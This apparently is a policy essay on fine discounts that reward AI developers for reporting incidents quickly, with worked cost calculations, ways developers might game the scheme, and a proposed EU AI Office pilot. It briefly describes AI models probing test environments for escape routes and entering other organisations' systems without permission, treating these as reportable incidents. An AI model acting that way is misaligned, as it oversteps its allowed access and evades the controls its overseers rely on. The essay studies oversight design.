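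Now suppose the victim publishes a notice about the intrusion on Thursday, without knowing whose model was responsible, and the developer discovers its role the following Monday. Under the strict cut-off, the developer gets no discount, even if it calls the regulator within an hour. Without a concealment penalty, it would have no financial reason to come forward. With the penalty, reporting is cheaper than staying silent if the chance that somebody would trace the model is above 57%. Offering a 10% discount at this stage would lower that threshold only to 53%, which is too small a change to justify making silence more attractive before a notice is published.

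The strict rule is harsh on a developer that reports as soon as it knows. It could be harsher still if the victim had noticed the intrusion but told nobody, because the developer would then lose a discount it had every reason to expect. Alternatively, the discount could run from the developer's own discovery until the regulator or the public knows about the incident, whatever the victim has noticed privately. This would make the reward more predictable, but some discounts would go to developers reporting incidents that would have become known anyway. It would make no difference in this case, since the victim had already gone public.

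A near miss is different because hardly anyone outside the company could detect it. Suppose a model looks for a way out of a badly isolated test environment but doesn't find one. The developer could owe $150m for the poor isolation, the chance of detection is 5%, and a confidential report would lead to $5m of outside losses. Silence costs $7.75m on average (5% of $155m). Reporting costs $5m with the full waiver, but $80m with a 50% discount.

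A duty to report can coexist with this kind of leniency. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, protects the people who report, and requires authorities to remove identifying details.

Neither the scale nor the waiver gives a developer much reason to report an incident it is confident of hiding. Whistleblower rewards could reduce that confidence. Money was a factor in 27% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), even though rewards were rarely available. The study covers only cases in which somebody spoke up, so it cannot show how many more people would do so for a reward.

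### How developers could game the scheme

If a developer's engineers understand an incident on Monday but the developer doesn't report it until Friday, it should get 10% off the $300m fine. If it can persuade the regulator that they understood the incident only on Friday, it gets 50% off, which saves it another $120m. The developer could also tell staff to discuss warnings by phone, so that no record shows who knew what.

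The Department of Justice makes the company prove that it disclosed promptly, and an AI regulator could do the same. A developer that had not kept its alerts and internal messages would get no discount. The regulator would also need to check some of the records. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents and access to models. These requirements would mean more record-keeping, less privacy for employees, and a risk that developers make their monitors less sensitive so that fewer alerts start the disclosure period. Inspectors would therefore have to test the monitors as well as read the alerts.

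A developer could also send a first notice that revealed almost nothing, such as "we are reviewing unusual activity in a test environment". That would secure the 50% discount without helping the victim. The regulator should make the discount provisional, and withdraw it if the full report shows that the notice left out an important fact staff already knew. The developer should keep the discount if the omission was an honest mistake.

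This remedy could delay the notices it is meant to improve, because lawyers would want to check every line of a notice if $150m depended on it. American prosecutors face the same difficulty and, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, encourage companies to disclose before finishing an internal investigation. An AI regulator could reassure developers further by limiting the use of the first notice as evidence, as German data-protection law does. The regulator would then need other evidence for some cases.

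The opposite tactic is to report everything. If the fine is $300m, a notice is worth $150,000 even when the chance of a serious incident is only one in a thousand, and a developer could have an AI system write thousands of notices.

To earn a discount, each notice should identify a specific event and explain why it might be serious. Software could sort routine notices, much as the EPA's online portal automatically processes some disclosures. The regulator could also let a developer combine similar events in one report, as the European Code does, provided they have the same cause. Without that condition, a developer could hide a new kind of failure by adding it to an existing report.

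Stricter filters would lose some useful warnings. Sidhu and colleagues describe the argument that small incidents can together reveal a serious problem, but warn that wider reporting makes more work for companies and authorities. California faces this choice too. *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident reports among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks.

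### A pilot for the AI Office

The EU's AI Office would be a better place to run a trial than California, where penalties are too small for a useful test. The Commission must already consider commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. It could add an optional commitment to send a first notice within 24 hours, and publish the discount for keeping it. This would probably be easier than changing the AI Act, though the Commission's lawyers would have to confirm that the Act allows a fixed percentage discount.

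The pilot could begin with one type of incident, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission, and near misses of that type. Comparing how companies report these with how they report other serious cybersecurity incidents, which would stay under the old rules, would help separate the discount's effect from general changes in reporting. Giving the discount to only some developers would isolate its effect better, but the others could reasonably object to paying larger fines for the same conduct.

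Before the pilot started, the AI Office would need dated records of earlier incidents from each developer. It could then measure:

| Measure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hours from the first internal warning to the first notice, divided into discovery, attribution and decision | The discount should mainly shorten the decision |
| Hours until the victim receives a warning | A fast notice to officials may not help the victim |
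| Incidents that inspectors or outsiders find and the developer did not report | More reports may only mean more trivial ones |
| Important facts missing from first notices | Developers may send thin notices to secure the discount |
| Staff hours per notice, and the share withdrawn | The scheme may cost more than its information is worth |
| Number and severity of incidents per test run | Smaller fines may weaken prevention |

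Unreported incidents would be the hardest to count. *Deviant Machines* reports that a dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Inspectors could search a random sample of test logs for incidents that developers had missed or withheld, and estimate the total from the results. They would also need to know how many tests each developer had run, because a company that runs ten times as many may have more incidents without being more careless.

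The number of reports would limit what the pilot could show. Suppose developers currently report half of their incidents within 72 hours, and the discount raises that to 70%. A standard statistical test would need about 93 incidents before the change and 93 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If twelve developers had four incidents each a year, each set would take nearly two years to collect. It would probably take longer, because incidents at the same company tend to have similar causes and reach the regulator through the same managers.

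Near misses would provide more data sooner, and the AI Office could also use them to test whether early reports help other developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests giving agencies the authority to share anonymised findings with the industry. After each warning, the AI Office could ask the other developers whether they had searched for the same fault, what they found and how long it took. If a warning led three of them to close the same gap in their test environments, the early report would have helped even if the discount had brought it forward by only a day.
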